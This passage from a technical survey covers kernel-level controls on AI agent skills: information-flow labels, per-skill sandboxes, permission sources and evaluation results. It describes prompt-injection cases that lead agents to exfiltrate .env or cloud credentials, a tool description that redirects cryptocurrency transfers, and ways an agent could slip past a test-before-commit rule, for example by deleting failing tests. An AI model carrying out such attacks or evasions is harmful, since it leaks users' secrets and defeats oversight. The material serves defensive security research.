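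When information may have passed from one object to another, the kernel combines their states with an operation called a join:

⟨L₁, E₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨L₂, E₂⟩ = ⟨L₁ ∨ L₂, E₁ ∨ E₂⟩

The symbol ∨ means "or", applied bit by bit, so a bit is 1 in the result if it was 1 in either state. A join can therefore turn a bit on but never off. Cui and colleagues apply it in three situations, where P and Q are processes and O is a file or pipe:

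1. **P starts Q:** S(Q) ← S(Q) ⊔ S(P). The child gets its parent's labels.
2. **P gets write access to O:** S(O) ← S(O) ⊔ S(P). The file or pipe gets the writer's labels.
3. **P gets read access to O:** S(P) ← S(P) ⊔ S(O). The reader gets the labels of the file or pipe.

The restriction begins when a process opens a file that the contract marks `no_egress`. The kernel allows the open and sets the process's E to 1 in the same decision, so the process can't send anything in between.

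Now suppose the injected instruction makes the agent run `cat .env | python3 post.py`. `cat` writes the file to a pipe, and `post.py` reads the pipe and posts the text to the forum. The table shows the value of E after each step.

| Step | `cat` | Pipe | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python connects to the vendor's site | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `cat` opens `.env` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `cat` writes to the pipe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
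| Python reads from the pipe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Python tries to send the text | Refused | | |

Python never opened `.env`, and its connection was legitimate when first made. If the kernel checked only new connections, the passwords would go out over the existing one. ContractWarden therefore checks again each time a process sends data, even through an ordinary file write. Cui and colleagues report that the version of ActPlane they tested had no check on sending, so a process could connect, read the secret and then send it.

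ContractWarden allows communication over Unix sockets because the data stays on the machine, but it passes the sender's state to the receiver. The two ends of the socket have different inodes, so the kernel has to keep the state in a separate map until the receiver reads the data.

The task bits spread by the same rules. If one task writes a file and a process from another task reads it, that process picks up the first task's bit and has to follow both tasks' rules. Otherwise, a restricted skill could leave a secret in a temporary file for an unrestricted skill to upload.

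All of this tracking starts with a file, so the kernel cannot label the access token for invoice-upload, which arrives in an environment variable.

### Rules about what must happen first

A rule such as "run the tests before committing" also depends on earlier events. Zheng and colleagues looked for such rules in the AI agent instruction files of 64 popular software projects. They found 1,361 statements that required, forbade or set conditions on an action. Of these, 16% depended on the order of events or on where data came from, and 81% of the projects had at least one such statement. The largest group, about 40%, concerned the development process. Common patterns included release checklists and rules that one file must change when another does.

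ActPlane has a small language for writing these rules. Each rule has up to five parts:

- The **source** is a program, file or network address that gives its label to whatever it influences.
- The **target operation** is the action to control, such as starting a program or opening a connection.
- The **effect** is to block the operation, kill the process or notify the agent.
- The optional **gate** is a condition that lifts the rule, such as an earlier event or a particular parent process.
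- The **reason** is a message for the agent.

The two rules below follow ActPlane's style. One protects the passwords in `.env`, and the other requires tests before a commit in a Python project.

```
source SECRET = file "**/.env"
source AGENT  = exec "codex"

rule keep-passwords:
  block connect endpoint "*"
  if SECRET
  because "This process may have read passwords."

rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
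  if AGENT
  unless after exec "pytest" exits 0 since write "**/*.py"
  because "Run pytest, then commit again."
```

In `test-first`, the source is the Codex program, whose label passes to every process it starts. The target is git with the argument "commit". The gate is the line starting with "unless", and each part of it closes a loophole.

The "since" clause closes the gate again after any later change to a Python file. Without it, the gate would stay open after the first successful test run, and the agent could then rewrite the whole program and commit it untested. The "exits 0" clause requires the tests to pass, because an exit status of 0 means success. If the rule omitted this clause, the gate would require only that the tests had started, so a failed run would count too. ActPlane reads the status when the test program ends and opens the gate only if the program ended normally with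 the required status.

| Event | May the agent commit afterwards? |
|---|---|
| The agent edits `app.py` | No |
| pytest finds an error and exits with 1 | No |
| The agent corrects `app.py` | No |
| pytest exits with 0 | Yes |
| The agent edits `utils.py` | No |
| `release.sh` runs `git commit` | No, and the kernel kills git |
| pytest exits with 0 | Yes |

The attempt from `release.sh` fails even though the harness never received a command containing "git commit". The kernel reports only the rule's number, and ActPlane's ordinary software looks up the reason and passes it to the agent. Without this explanation, the agent would see only "Operation not permitted" and might not realise that running the tests would fix the problem.

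The gate doesn't check whether any tests ran. `pytest --version` prints a version number and exits with 0, which would open the gate without running a test. The agent could also delete a failing test so that the rest pass. Conversely, `python3 -m pytest` runs the real tests but would leave the gate closed, because the program it starts is called python3. The rule is a good safeguard against an agent that forgets to test, but it won't stop one that is trying to avoid testing. Zheng and colleagues make a similar distinction, claiming only that rules an agent writes for itself during a session help with compliance.

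Enforcing the rule also requires knowing that this project uses pytest. In the study, 95% of the rules that depended on earlier events left out this kind of detail, and the agent had to find it in the project or the current task. A skill's manifest could supply it, but only if the skill was written for one project or used a placeholder for the test command.

In the kernel, each label is one bit in a 64-bit number called a mask. Suppose AGENT has the value 1 and SECRET the value 2. A Codex process starts with mask 1. When it reads `.env`, the kernel computes 1 ∨ 2 = 3, and `keep-passwords` then applies because the bit for SECRET is on. These operations are fast, but a mask can represent at most 64 labels.

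ActPlane also allows at most 128 rules at once. The largest project in the study had 66 policies, but a policy can expand into several rules, so a large project that also loads many skills might reach the limit.

### When labels spread too far

A label shows only that information may have reached a process. The kernel can observe a program opening `.env` and later sending a request, but it can't follow the bytes through the program's memory. It therefore treats a program that reads the passwords in `.env` and then requests a weather forecast the same way as one that sends the passwords.

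This can quickly restrict work that has nothing to do with the secret. Suppose config-check reads `.env` and then appends the word "done" to a shared log. The log now has the label. Another skill reads the log to write a summary, gets the label too, and can no longer check for software updates. Each new reader can pass the label to more files. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this label creep and warns that it can make agents unusable without safe, automatic rules for removing labels.

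The agent itself is especially likely to pick up labels because a harness normally reads a command's output through a pipe. If config-check prints "two settings missing" after reading `.env`, ContractWarden's third rule gives the harness the label along with the message. The kernel would then block the harness's connection to a model on a remote server, and the agent would stop working. Cui and colleagues leave tests with realistic agents to future work, so they don't show how often this would happen.

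An exception for the model's server would keep the agent running. But if a command prints the passwords, the harness would send them to the model's provider in the next prompt. If the passwords must never leave the machine, the user has to keep them out of the command's output or run the model locally.

In their work on AgentKernel, Zou and colleagues describe a choice between using one label for a whole session and labeling each item in the agent's memory separately. A session label won't miss a flow, but it soon puts everything under the same restriction. Separate labels are more convenient but require working out which sources each item came from. An attacker can write text that obscures those origins, so an item may get too weak a label. AgentKernel uses separate labels despite this risk and relies on an eBPF allowlist as a backstop.

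### Letting a labelled process use the network

Argus makes its exception for destinations that come from the user's request. Kashyap and colleagues give it a list of sensitive paths, including `.env` files and the folders for SSH and cloud credentials. A process that opens one of them gets a label, which then spreads through files, pipes and child processes much as in ContractWarden. Argus also follows the label back to the agent through command output, because the model can copy a password from that output into its next command even though no file connects the two processes. Every command the agent starts during the rest of the session then has the label.

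A labelled process may still contact a server that the user named. Other servers on the administrator's allowlist, such as a package registry, are normally open to every process, but a labelled one has to wait while a language model decides whether to allow the connection. In Kashyap and colleagues' example, the user asks for a fix to a failing test. An injected instruction makes the agent read its AWS credentials with `cat` and pipe them to `curl`, a program for web requests. Argus holds the connection, finds that the user never mentioned the destination, and kills `curl`. The agent is told that the command failed and continues with the test.

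This lets the agent do much more of its work than a complete network ban would, but it protects less. If the user asks config-check to use the vendor's site, a labelled process is allowed to send data there, so Argus wouldn't stop it from posting the passwords in the forum. Servers that host many people's content, such as GitHub, create the same problem. The language model can also make wrong decisions, which can let a secret out or cause Argus to kill a harmless command.

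ActPlane lets the author of a rule switch it off and clear its labels from processes under the author's control. Its policy domains stop an agent from doing this to rules set by a higher authority. The safety of clearing labels depends on the author's judgement, so an agent that wrote its own rule against leaking passwords could clear the label after reading a persuasive web page. If the rule came from the user, the agent has to stop and wait for someone with the authority to clear the label.

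The language also has a way to name a program that removes a label, such as a tool that strips passwords from a file. None of the 607 policies that Zheng and colleagues translated into ActPlane rules used this feature, so its practical value is unknown.

Zheng and colleagues also suggest starting a fresh subprocess, which clears inherited labels. That lets a long session resume, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule that a child process inherits its parent's labels. It would also be dangerous if the agent could do it freely, because the agent could read a password, put it in the new process's command line and have that unlabeled process send it. A trusted launcher that builds the command without using any text from the agent would be safer.

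ContractWarden cannot remove a label during a task. Deleting the `no_egress` rule prevents new labels, but processes and files that already have one keep it. This is the safest of the three choices, because neither a confused agent nor a malicious skill can get a label removed, but it is also the least convenient. The user can sometimes avoid the problem by reordering the work. If config-check downloads the list of settings before it opens `.env`, it won't need the network afterwards. Starting a new task is less reliable, because the new task picks up the label as soon as it reads a file that the old one wrote.

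Cui and colleagues say that restoring network access should require a trusted mechanism outside the task, such as an independently authorised release. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a mechanism that permits a single transmission. The permission covers one sender, one destination and one exact message, and records the versions of the source data and the policy. If the agent changes the message after approval, the permission no longer applies. For config-check, the user could approve a bug report to the vendor without reopening the network for anything else. But someone has to read each message carefully, and the system can't control what the recipient does with it.

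More precise tracking would reduce the need for exceptions. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, traces the command's system calls, and holds its web requests at a proxy. It determines what the command did, compares this with the policy, and then keeps or discards the changes.

Tether keeps the label for what the model has read separate from the labels on files. If the agent reads a password and then copies a public file, Argus gives the copy the agent's label, because the copying program inherits that label. Tether bases the copy's label on the original file and the destination folder, so a public file normally stays public. The label on the model's context still only grows.

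Even so, Tether can't determine exactly what happens inside a program. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them. With one policy for all tasks, it wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one coding benchmark and 5.0% on another. These figures cover only runs in which it could trace every action. Data that passes through a database or a background service is harder to follow, so the policy must either block such services or leave a gap. The trusted computing base also grows to include the tracer, the temporary file system, the proxy and the code that interprets the trace.

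### The idea in HiStar and Flume

Operating-system researchers worked on the same problem long before AI agents. In 2006, *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues) presented an operating system in which every kernel object has a label. Ordinary systems either allow a program to read a file or forbid it. HiStar can also let a program read a file but prevent it from exporting the contents.

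The HiStar paper's main example is a virus scanner, which has to read all of a user's private files but should not send them anywhere. The scanner, ClamAV, had over 40,000 lines of code, too many to check easily by hand. HiStar runs it under a separate 110-line program called `wrap`, which creates a new kind of label for the scanner and is the only program that can remove it. The scanner can start helper programs and write temporary files, but its results reach the user only through `wrap`, so the privacy of the files depends on `wrap`'s code rather than the scanner's.

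The same arrangement would suit config-check. A small trusted program could start the skill, wait for its answer and pass on only "complete" or "incomplete". The harness would get a useful result without the label, and a malicious skill could reveal very little in each run. The agent would not see the detailed list of missing settings, but the trusted program could show it to the user directly. Zeldovich and colleagues acknowledge that labelled software can still leak information indirectly, for example by varying its processor use in a pattern that another program can measure.

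HiStar required a new operating system. Flume, published in 2007, brought similar controls to Linux by giving each process a label and checking its communication through a monitor that ran as an ordinary program. In both systems, a process normally raises its own label before it reads secret data. ContractWarden, ActPlane and Argus attach labels automatically instead, which lets them work with existing programs such as `cat` and Python. The drawback is that a program can lose network access by reading a file, and the first sign is a failed connection or send.

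### The same tracking for an audit trail

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to reconstruct events afterwards, without blocking anything. An agent might start a script that writes a file and exits, and an unrelated program might read the file an hour later. The harness's log contains at most the command that started the script. Agent-Warden labels the file when the script writes it and labels the program when it reads the file, so an investigator can trace the program's data back to the agent.

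Agent-Warden copies labels from parent processes to their children, from processes to the files they write, and from files to the processes that read them. When a child process exits, Agent-Warden also copies its label to the parent, even if the child returned no data, to preserve the link to short-lived processes. ContractWarden deliberately omits this exit rule, and one of its tests confirms that a restricted child can exit without restricting its parent.

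The difference makes sense because a mistaken link has different consequences in the two systems. In an audit, it may waste an investigator's time, while in ContractWarden it would take away the parent's network access. Agent-Warden can also wait until a read or write has succeeded before recording anything, whereas a system that blocks operations has to decide beforehand.

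## Deciding whose permissions apply to an operation

Suppose a user has both invoice-upload and config-check installed and asks the agent to get a project ready and then send this month's invoices. The agent reads both SKILL.md files and runs a command it wrote itself, `grep TOKEN .env`. Config-check's manifest allows reading `.env`, but invoice-upload's doesn't. The kernel has to apply one of the two manifests or a third policy, based only on a process that the harness started.

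### What the kernel can attribute to a skill

A bundled script is easy to attribute, because upload.py's process carries the skill's number and passes it to its child processes.

The `grep` command has no such link. Both skills' instructions are in the context window along with the user's request, and the model's reply depends on all of them. Config-check's instructions may have prompted the command, or the model may have run it to find the token that upload.py needs. Asking the model which skill it is following wouldn't reliably identify the skill, because the model can be wrong and an injected instruction can change its answer. A skill's text also stays in the context after its task ends, so it can influence commands much later in the session.

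Even a bundled script can end up serving another skill. If the model follows an instruction in config-check to run upload.py on a different folder, the kernel will correctly attribute the process to invoice-upload and apply that skill's manifest. This is the confused deputy problem again, because one skill is using another's permissions.

### What several skills can do together

A harness that can't attribute commands will usually run them all in one sandbox, which has to allow whatever any loaded skill needs:

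session permissions = permissions of skill 1 ∪ … ∪ permissions of skill n

The union also allows combinations that appear in neither manifest:

| Data | Sent to the accounting service | Sent to the settings vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Allowed by invoice-upload | Allowed only by the union |
| `.env` | Allowed only by the union | Allowed by config-check |

If ten skills each have permission to read their own data and contact their own server, their manifests describe ten routes for data, but the union of their permissions allows a hundred, because data from any skill can go to any of the servers.

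Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often skills that look safe separately become risky together. They downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub and searched their text and code for signs of eight capabilities: reading files, writing files, outgoing connections, incoming connections, reading environment variables, starting processes, using credentials and collecting system information. They defined ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. A skill fails the check if it has every capability in at least one combination.

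869 skills failed this test individually. Invoice-upload and config-check would also fail, since each reads files and makes outgoing connections. The remaining 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, of which 47,075 (22.25%) failed when the researchers combined their capabilities. A pair can match several patterns.

| Forbidden pattern | Capabilities | Pairs flagged | Real risks in a sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
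| Data exfiltration | Read files, connect out | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | Read environment, connect out | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | Use credentials, connect out | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | Use credentials, read files, connect out | 6,996 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | Collect system information, connect out | 2,968 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | Read environment, start processes | 1,176 | 9 |
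| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start processes | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | Connect out, write files, start processes | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Use credentials, connect out, start processes | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | Accept connections, start processes | 56 | 1 |

Most of the flagged pairs weren't real risks. The search matched ordinary prose as well as code, so a sentence such as "no API keys needed" could count as using credentials. Two language models and then a person reviewed 200 of the matches, and the last column shows the results. Weighted by how common each pattern is, 18.2% of matches were real (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). Wang and colleagues estimate from this that about 4% of the pairs carry a real risk. The estimate is rough because it assumes a pair's matches are either all real or all false, and because the only human reviewer saw the models' verdicts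 first.

They also propose a check at installation that compares a new skill with those already present. It takes less than a millisecond but would raise many false alarms. Ten skills chosen at random from the 651 form 45 pairs. On average, the check would flag about ten of these, and about two would be real risks. The faster version, which examines the whole set of skills, can instead miss real risks because it warns only when a pattern first appears. Once a user has one skill that reads files and connects to the network, the check does not flag that pattern again.

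A risky combination of skills doesn't make a model more likely to misuse it. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download a script and run it, changing only which skills were in the prompt. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with a pair that matched the dropper pattern. The models had no tools and only replied in text, but the result makes sense because an agent with its user's full access can download and run a script whatever skills it has. The union of the skills' permissions starts to matter when a sandbox enforces the manifests, because it then limits what a hijacked agent can reach.

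### A separate sandbox for each skill

One way to avoid the union is to give each component its own sandbox. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) does this for tool servers, which are separate programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Each server runs in its own Docker container, so every operation inside the container belongs to that server.

An AgentBound manifest lists general capabilities, such as reading files or making outgoing connections, without naming a folder or a host. The user supplies these details when the agent starts the server, for example by approving read-only access to one project folder. The container then receives only that folder, the approved environment variables and firewall rules for the approved addresses. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound aborts the run. Developers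 can put fixed details, such as the address of a server's only web service, in the manifest.

Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers from their code and documentation. They sent 96 of these to the servers' developers, most of whom didn't reply. Developers accepted 17 and rejected 4, which gives the reported accuracy of 80.9%. For 48 servers, the researchers also wrote manifests by hand and compared them with the generated ones, capability by capability. The two agreed on 787 of 816 decisions (96.4%), but many of those decisions were easy, such as whether a server needs the microphone. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Most of the errors were missing capabilities, which would stop a server from working rather than expose its user.

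In tests on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped attacks in nine, including a maps server that secretly switched to a different host. The containers added roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's startup and an average of less than a millisecond to each later operation.

One attack that AgentBound didn't stop shows the limit of attributing operations by process. A server for telling the time had a tool description with instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address. A second, benign server would make the transfer, which it had permission to do. AgentBound can attribute the transfer to the second server but can't trace it to the first server's tool description.

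Skills are harder to separate than tool servers because many consist mainly of text, and some have no script at all. *sharkcage* (wan0net, 2026), an add-on for the OpenClaw agent, therefore uses two kinds of sandbox. Each skill's code runs in a sandbox with only that skill's approved capabilities, while commands from the model run under a policy for the session. Each skill also gets its own token for a local proxy, which blocks connections to local services the user hasn't approved. This keeps one skill's script away from another's files and servers, but a command from the model, such as `grep TOKEN .env`, would run under the session's policy whichever skill prompted it.

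Sharkcage is at an early stage. An AI wrote most of the code, and wan0net recommends running it on a disposable virtual machine. The project's documentation describes automated security reviews but no tests against malicious skills.

The session's policy still has to be defined. Allowing the union of the skills' permissions brings back the original problem. Almost nothing will work under the intersection, because invoice-upload and config-check share little more than the Python runtime. A reasonable compromise is to let the model's own commands work on ordinary project files and to reserve secrets and network access for bundled scripts. Config-check would then need a script to read `.env`, and the kernel could attribute the read to that script.

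### A sub-agent for each skill

The main agent can start a sub-agent, a separate run of the model with its own context window, to do part of a task. If the sub-agent loads only the config-check skill, the harness can attribute every command the sub-agent runs to that skill, including commands the model writes itself.

ActPlane's policy domains provide a way to enforce this. A domain is the set of rules for a process and its descendants, and each new domain inherits its parent's rules:

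policy(child) = policy(parent) + the child's own rules

ActPlane's rules are restrictions, so adding one can only reduce what the child may do. The kernel keeps a map from each process to its domain and a record of the rules that each domain inherited. When an agent submits a new rule, a checker in the kernel rejects it if it would change an inherited one. The checker also rejects new labels that would open an inherited gate, so an agent under the `test-first` rule can't get around it by declaring that some other program counts as the tests.

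A child domain can never have more access than its parent, so a main agent that starts one sub-agent for invoice-upload and another for config-check needs the permissions of both. Splitting the skills between sub-agents therefore doesn't reduce the main agent's exposure. A trusted launcher outside the agent could solve this by starting each sub-agent in its own domain, leaving the main agent with very little access.

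The harness also has to run each sub-agent in a separate process or put each command in the right domain when it starts. The sub-agents still exchange text through the main agent. If a malicious skill gets its instructions into a request that the main agent passes on, the sub-agent running with config-check's permissions may follow them.

### Matching commands to the model's replies

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, try to recover the connection from evidence. Their system works in four steps:

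1. eBPF probes on the encryption library copy the model's requests and replies while they are still readable.
2. Other eBPF programs record what the agent's process tree does with programs, files and the network.
3. A background program links these events to the model's replies. It checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and whether a file name, address or command in the reply reappears in the system call.
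4. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

In one test, an agent had to build a program whose README pointed to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent read the system's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. One test is too little evidence to estimate how many attacks AgentSight would catch. AgentSight also only observes, so the list had already left the machine by the time the attack was identified.

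AgentSight connects an operation to a reply, but not to a skill. An investigator could look for the responsible skill in the captured request, which contains the text of every loaded skill. If only one skill mentions the server that received the data, that is a good clue, although a hostile author could avoid naming it. For something as common as `.env`, the text may not help at all. Two commands running at once could also easily make the timing ambiguous, although Zheng and colleagues say that their three signals definitively establish cause.

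| Approach | What it can attribute | What it can't attribute |
|---|---|---|
| A container per tool server (AgentBound) | Everything the server's processes do | The text that led the model to call the server |
| A sandbox per skill (Sharkcage) | What a skill's bundled code does | Commands the model writes itself |
| A sub-agent per skill in its own domain (ActPlane) | Bundled scripts and the sub-agent's own commands | Instructions that arrive through the main agent |
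| Matching replies to events (AgentSight) | An operation to a likely reply from the model | Which of several loaded skills shaped the reply |

### Who can grant a permission

Identifying the skill that caused an operation does not establish who had the right to permit it. The possible sources of authority fail in different ways when the skill's author is malicious, the agent reads an injected instruction, or the user is in a hurry.

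| Source of authority | Malicious author | Injected instruction | Hurried user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author's manifest | Can list anything | Can't alter a signed manifest, but can use all it allows | Has no chance to object |
| Consent at installation | Can make excessive access look plausible | Can't answer a prompt the model never receives | Approves once for every later task |
| A contract for each task (ContractWarden) | May influence the model's suggestions | Can't change the contract after the task starts | Accepts the suggestions unread |
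| The agent's own rules (ActPlane) | Can persuade the agent not to add any | Can do the same, but inherited rules remain | Depends on the inherited rules |
| The user's request (Argus) | Gets no permission from SKILL.md | Gets no permission from material the agent reads | May paste an attacker's text into the request |

Sharkcage treats the skill author's manifest as a request and asks the user to approve it at installation. It shows the risk level of each capability, and if the skill has no manifest, it infers one from the code. Later approval prompts go to the user's chat channel and never to the model, so injected text can't answer them. But a careless approval at installation still applies to every later task. AgentBound asks again whenever a permission needs a detail that changes, such as the folder. This makes approvals more precise, but people will probably pay less attention as the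 prompts multiply.

ContractWarden asks the user to confirm a contract for each task. Cui and colleagues say this establishes who authorised the limits but doesn't establish whether the choices were right. One of their speed tests used 14 files, and a user with a list that long would face 14 decisions before every task. A hurried user will tend to accept whatever the model proposed, and if the model has read a malicious skill, the proposal may be the attacker's. Cui and colleagues haven't tested the system with users, and they list decision time, alert fatigue and contract quality as open questions.

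ActPlane lets the agent write rules itself. In tests, a model translated policies into rules for about three cents each. Any rule loaded before the agent starts is trusted and has higher authority, even if another model wrote it. According to Zheng and colleagues, an attacker who controls the agent can at worst leave it with no rules of its own, and the inherited ones still apply. An attacker could also make the agent add rules that block its own work, which wastes time but doesn't expose data. Since the agent can only remove access, someone else has to grant the initial permissions.

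### Permissions from the user's own words

Argus derives permissions from the task the user typed. The difficulty is in establishing what the user typed, because harnesses often put command output and web pages in the same part of the model's input as the user's messages. Kashyap and colleagues handle this in several steps:

1. A probe on the encryption library copies the agent's requests to the model, and Argus extracts the text marked as coming from the user.
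2. Argus accepts the text only if it matches input that the kernel recorded arriving on the agent's command line, through its terminal or standard input, or through a local socket that the administrator configured.
3. A language model receives only this text and lists the files and servers it names, along with what the user wants to do with each.
4. Ordinary code discards any file or server that doesn't appear word for word in the request. It also discards permission to change or delete a file unless the model can quote the words that asked for it.
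5. Argus writes the remaining permissions into BPF maps that the agent can't change.

If the user writes "Summarize ~/docs/report.txt", the agent may read that file. If the agent then tries to delete the file, Argus holds the deletion and uses a second model to check whether it fits the request. The deletion can proceed only if the second model approves it with a confidence of at least 0.7, and the approval covers only that operation.

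Text from the conversation never adds permissions. A model often repeats names from the pages it reads, so if its messages could grant permissions, an injected instruction could lead to its own approval. The same rule applies to a SKILL.md file, which the agent also reads, so a malicious author can't gain permissions by writing "the user has approved this upload" in it.

The word-for-word check is useful but doesn't account for negation. The request "do not delete report.txt" contains the words "delete report.txt". Argus instructs the model not to list forbidden actions, but if the model lists this one by mistake, the check won't catch it.

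Argus also gives the agent permission to read and change everything in its working directory, whatever the request says. This suits a programmer working in a project folder, but a hurried user who starts the agent in their home folder grants much more access than they intended.

The largest gap is text that the user pastes in. In Anthropic's exercise, an employee pasted the attacker's prompt into Claude Code, and Argus would have treated it as a genuine request. Kashyap and colleagues tested this kind of attack by putting malicious instructions in the task itself. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, 14 of 15 attacks succeeded despite Argus. None succeeded against the other three models, but two of those resisted all 15 even without Argus.

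A user's request also leaves out details that a skill needs. "Upload this month's invoices" doesn't name api.ledger.example, so Argus would have to check the connection with its second model unless an administrator had already allowed that server. The manifest names the server but doesn't describe the current task. Using both would work better than using either alone, with the manifest setting the outer limit and the request narrowing it.

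### When a task needs less than the skill may do

A skill's permissions can be correct in general and still be too broad for a particular request. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of repo-assistant, a skill that analyses code repositories. One user asks for a report that includes details of the computer to be sent to a configured server, so the skill needs to collect those details and send the report. Both actions are excessive when another user only wants a local summary of risky changes.

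Wu and colleagues call an action over-privileged if it fails either of two tests:

over-privileged = not authorised by the request, or not needed to complete it

SkillScope first maps a skill's instructions and code and picks out actions that might be excessive. A language model then writes user requests that would lead to those actions and creates sample files where necessary. SkillScope runs the skill twice for each request, the second time with the suspicious action removed. A model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still did what the user wanted.

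SkillScope had an F1 score of 94.53% on 200 skills that the researchers had labelled by hand. They then applied it to 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590, or nearly one in ten. Some were clearly suspicious, such as deep-work, which charts the user's working hours but also told the agent to collect the computer's network settings and command history and send them out. But the total includes carelessly designed skills as well as malicious ones, and each result shows only that an action was excessive for at least one of the generated requests. The second test can also be too strict. It could fail a skill that backs up a file before editing it, because the edit works without the backup.

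SkillScope rewrites the skill so that the action happens only under a stated condition, such as the user having asked to send the report. In its tests, this reduced excessive actions by 88.56%, and every legitimate task still worked. But a condition in SKILL.md is another instruction to the model, and an injected message could falsely claim that the user had asked.

Kernel checks would be harder to talk around. If the user only wants to know how many invoices are in the folder, the loader can start invoice-upload without a map entry for the accounting service, and any attempt to connect will fail. The permissions for each run would then be:

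permissions for this run = manifest ∩ operator's policy ∩ what today's task needs

A program can compare the manifest with the operator's policy because both are lists. But working out what the task needs requires interpreting the user's words, and "check the invoices with accounting" might or might not include sending them. If the loader treats the request as permission to send them, the kernel will allow the upload.

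## Testing enforcement and measuring its cost

If invoice-upload sends more invoices than the user wanted, its permissions were too broad. If it reads an SSH key that the manifest doesn't list, a kernel check has failed. A single security score would mix these cases together, so an evaluator should answer four questions separately:

1. Does the kernel refuse what the rule forbids?
2. Does the rule match what its author intended?
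3. Can the agent still finish its task?
4. How much does the enforcement cost?

The published tests of ContractWarden, ActPlane, Argus and SkillGuard each answer some of these questions. The people who built each system also ran its tests.

### Checking that the kernel refuses

Cui and colleagues tested 19 properties of ContractWarden 30 times each, in random order, and all 570 runs passed. Each property had an expected result fixed in advance, so nobody had to judge whether a run passed.

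Several tests check both that a forbidden operation fails and that a permitted one succeeds. In one, a process sends data over a connection, reads a `no_egress` file and tries to send again. The first send must succeed and the second must fail. If the test checked only the second send, a machine with no network connection would pass.

The tests check both what each system call returns and what it changes on the machine. When Cui and colleagues tested ActPlane on the same properties, it returned an error when a process tried to create a file, but left an empty file behind. A test that checked only the error code would have passed this. The audit log would be even weaker evidence, because the enforcement software writes it. For ContractWarden, the researchers tried to write, create, shorten, rename and delete protected files, then checked that no forbidden change remained. They also loaded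 invalid contracts and simulated setup failures, six cases in all, to confirm that the task never started.

Thirty passes are good evidence against a fault that occurs every time, but weaker evidence against one that depends on timing. A fault that appears in one run in a hundred has about a 74% chance of not appearing in 30 independent runs. As a rule of thumb, n runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 30 runs rule out rates above about 10%.

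A perfect score also doesn't mean that every file is safe. One of the 19 tests confirms that a folder rule still applies 31 levels down, as documented, but level 32 is outside ContractWarden's stated scope.

ActPlane passed nine of the 19 properties, failed three, partly met four, didn't support two and handled one differently. Besides the empty file, the main problems were that ActPlane lacked a check on sending data and didn't follow data through Unix sockets. Cui and colleagues warn against reading the other ten results as general failures. The properties come from ContractWarden's own threat model and don't cover all of ActPlane's rules about the order of events. The team also ran each property only once on ActPlane. The results are useful as a list of gaps to check, but they don't give a reliable pass rate.

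### Checking that the rule matches the intention

Zheng and colleagues tested the whole path from a sentence in a project's instructions to the agent's behaviour. They took 38 rules from 15 projects, of which 20 concerned a single operation and 18 depended on earlier events. For each rule, a coding agent produced five traces, which are recordings of realistic work. It knew the rule but not how any system would enforce it. The five traces were:

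- a permitted action close to the limit of the rule
- harmless work that resembles a violation
- a violation in an ordinary tool call
- a violation inside a script
- a violation hidden in a supporting file, behind a harmless-looking command

This gave 190 traces, of which 76 complied with the rules and 114 violated them. A separate model translated the rules into each system's policy format without seeing the traces. The researchers then replayed each trace and let the tested agent continue for up to five more tool steps. An outcome counted as correct if the agent corrected a violation or if compliant work continued without interference.

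The ActPlane paper compares ActPlane with four other systems. Three work on tool calls. One asks a language model about each call, one searches the call for forbidden text, and one, FIDES, tracks data between calls. The fourth is ActPlane's own kernel engine without the explanations it normally gives the agent.

| System | Correct outcomes | Violations put right, of 114 | Compliant traces disturbed, of 76 |
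|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model filter | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

A system that did nothing would score about 40%, since it would correctly allow all 76 compliant traces. The three tool-call systems were therefore only slightly better than no enforcement. They did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the hidden ones, which took indirect paths.

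ActPlane also disturbed 18 of the 76 compliant traces, or 24%. In 17 of these, the translating model had written a rule that was too broad. The traces were designed to stay close to the limits of the rules, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower.

Other rules were too narrow and missed violations. Zheng and colleagues showed the translating model the evidence from the 28 violations that ActPlane hadn't corrected and let it revise each rule once. This fixed 26 of them. Testing can improve rules, but here the model had already seen the traces used for the retest. The researchers also reran only those 28 cases, so the result doesn't show whether the revised rules interfered with harmless work more often.

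The same language model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran the tested agent and judged the outcomes. The judge could see whether enforcement had triggered. The team reviewed 50 random judgments, along with any the judge flagged as doubtful, and agreed with all of them. With DeepSeek-Pro V4 in both roles, ActPlane scored 77.4% and still came first.

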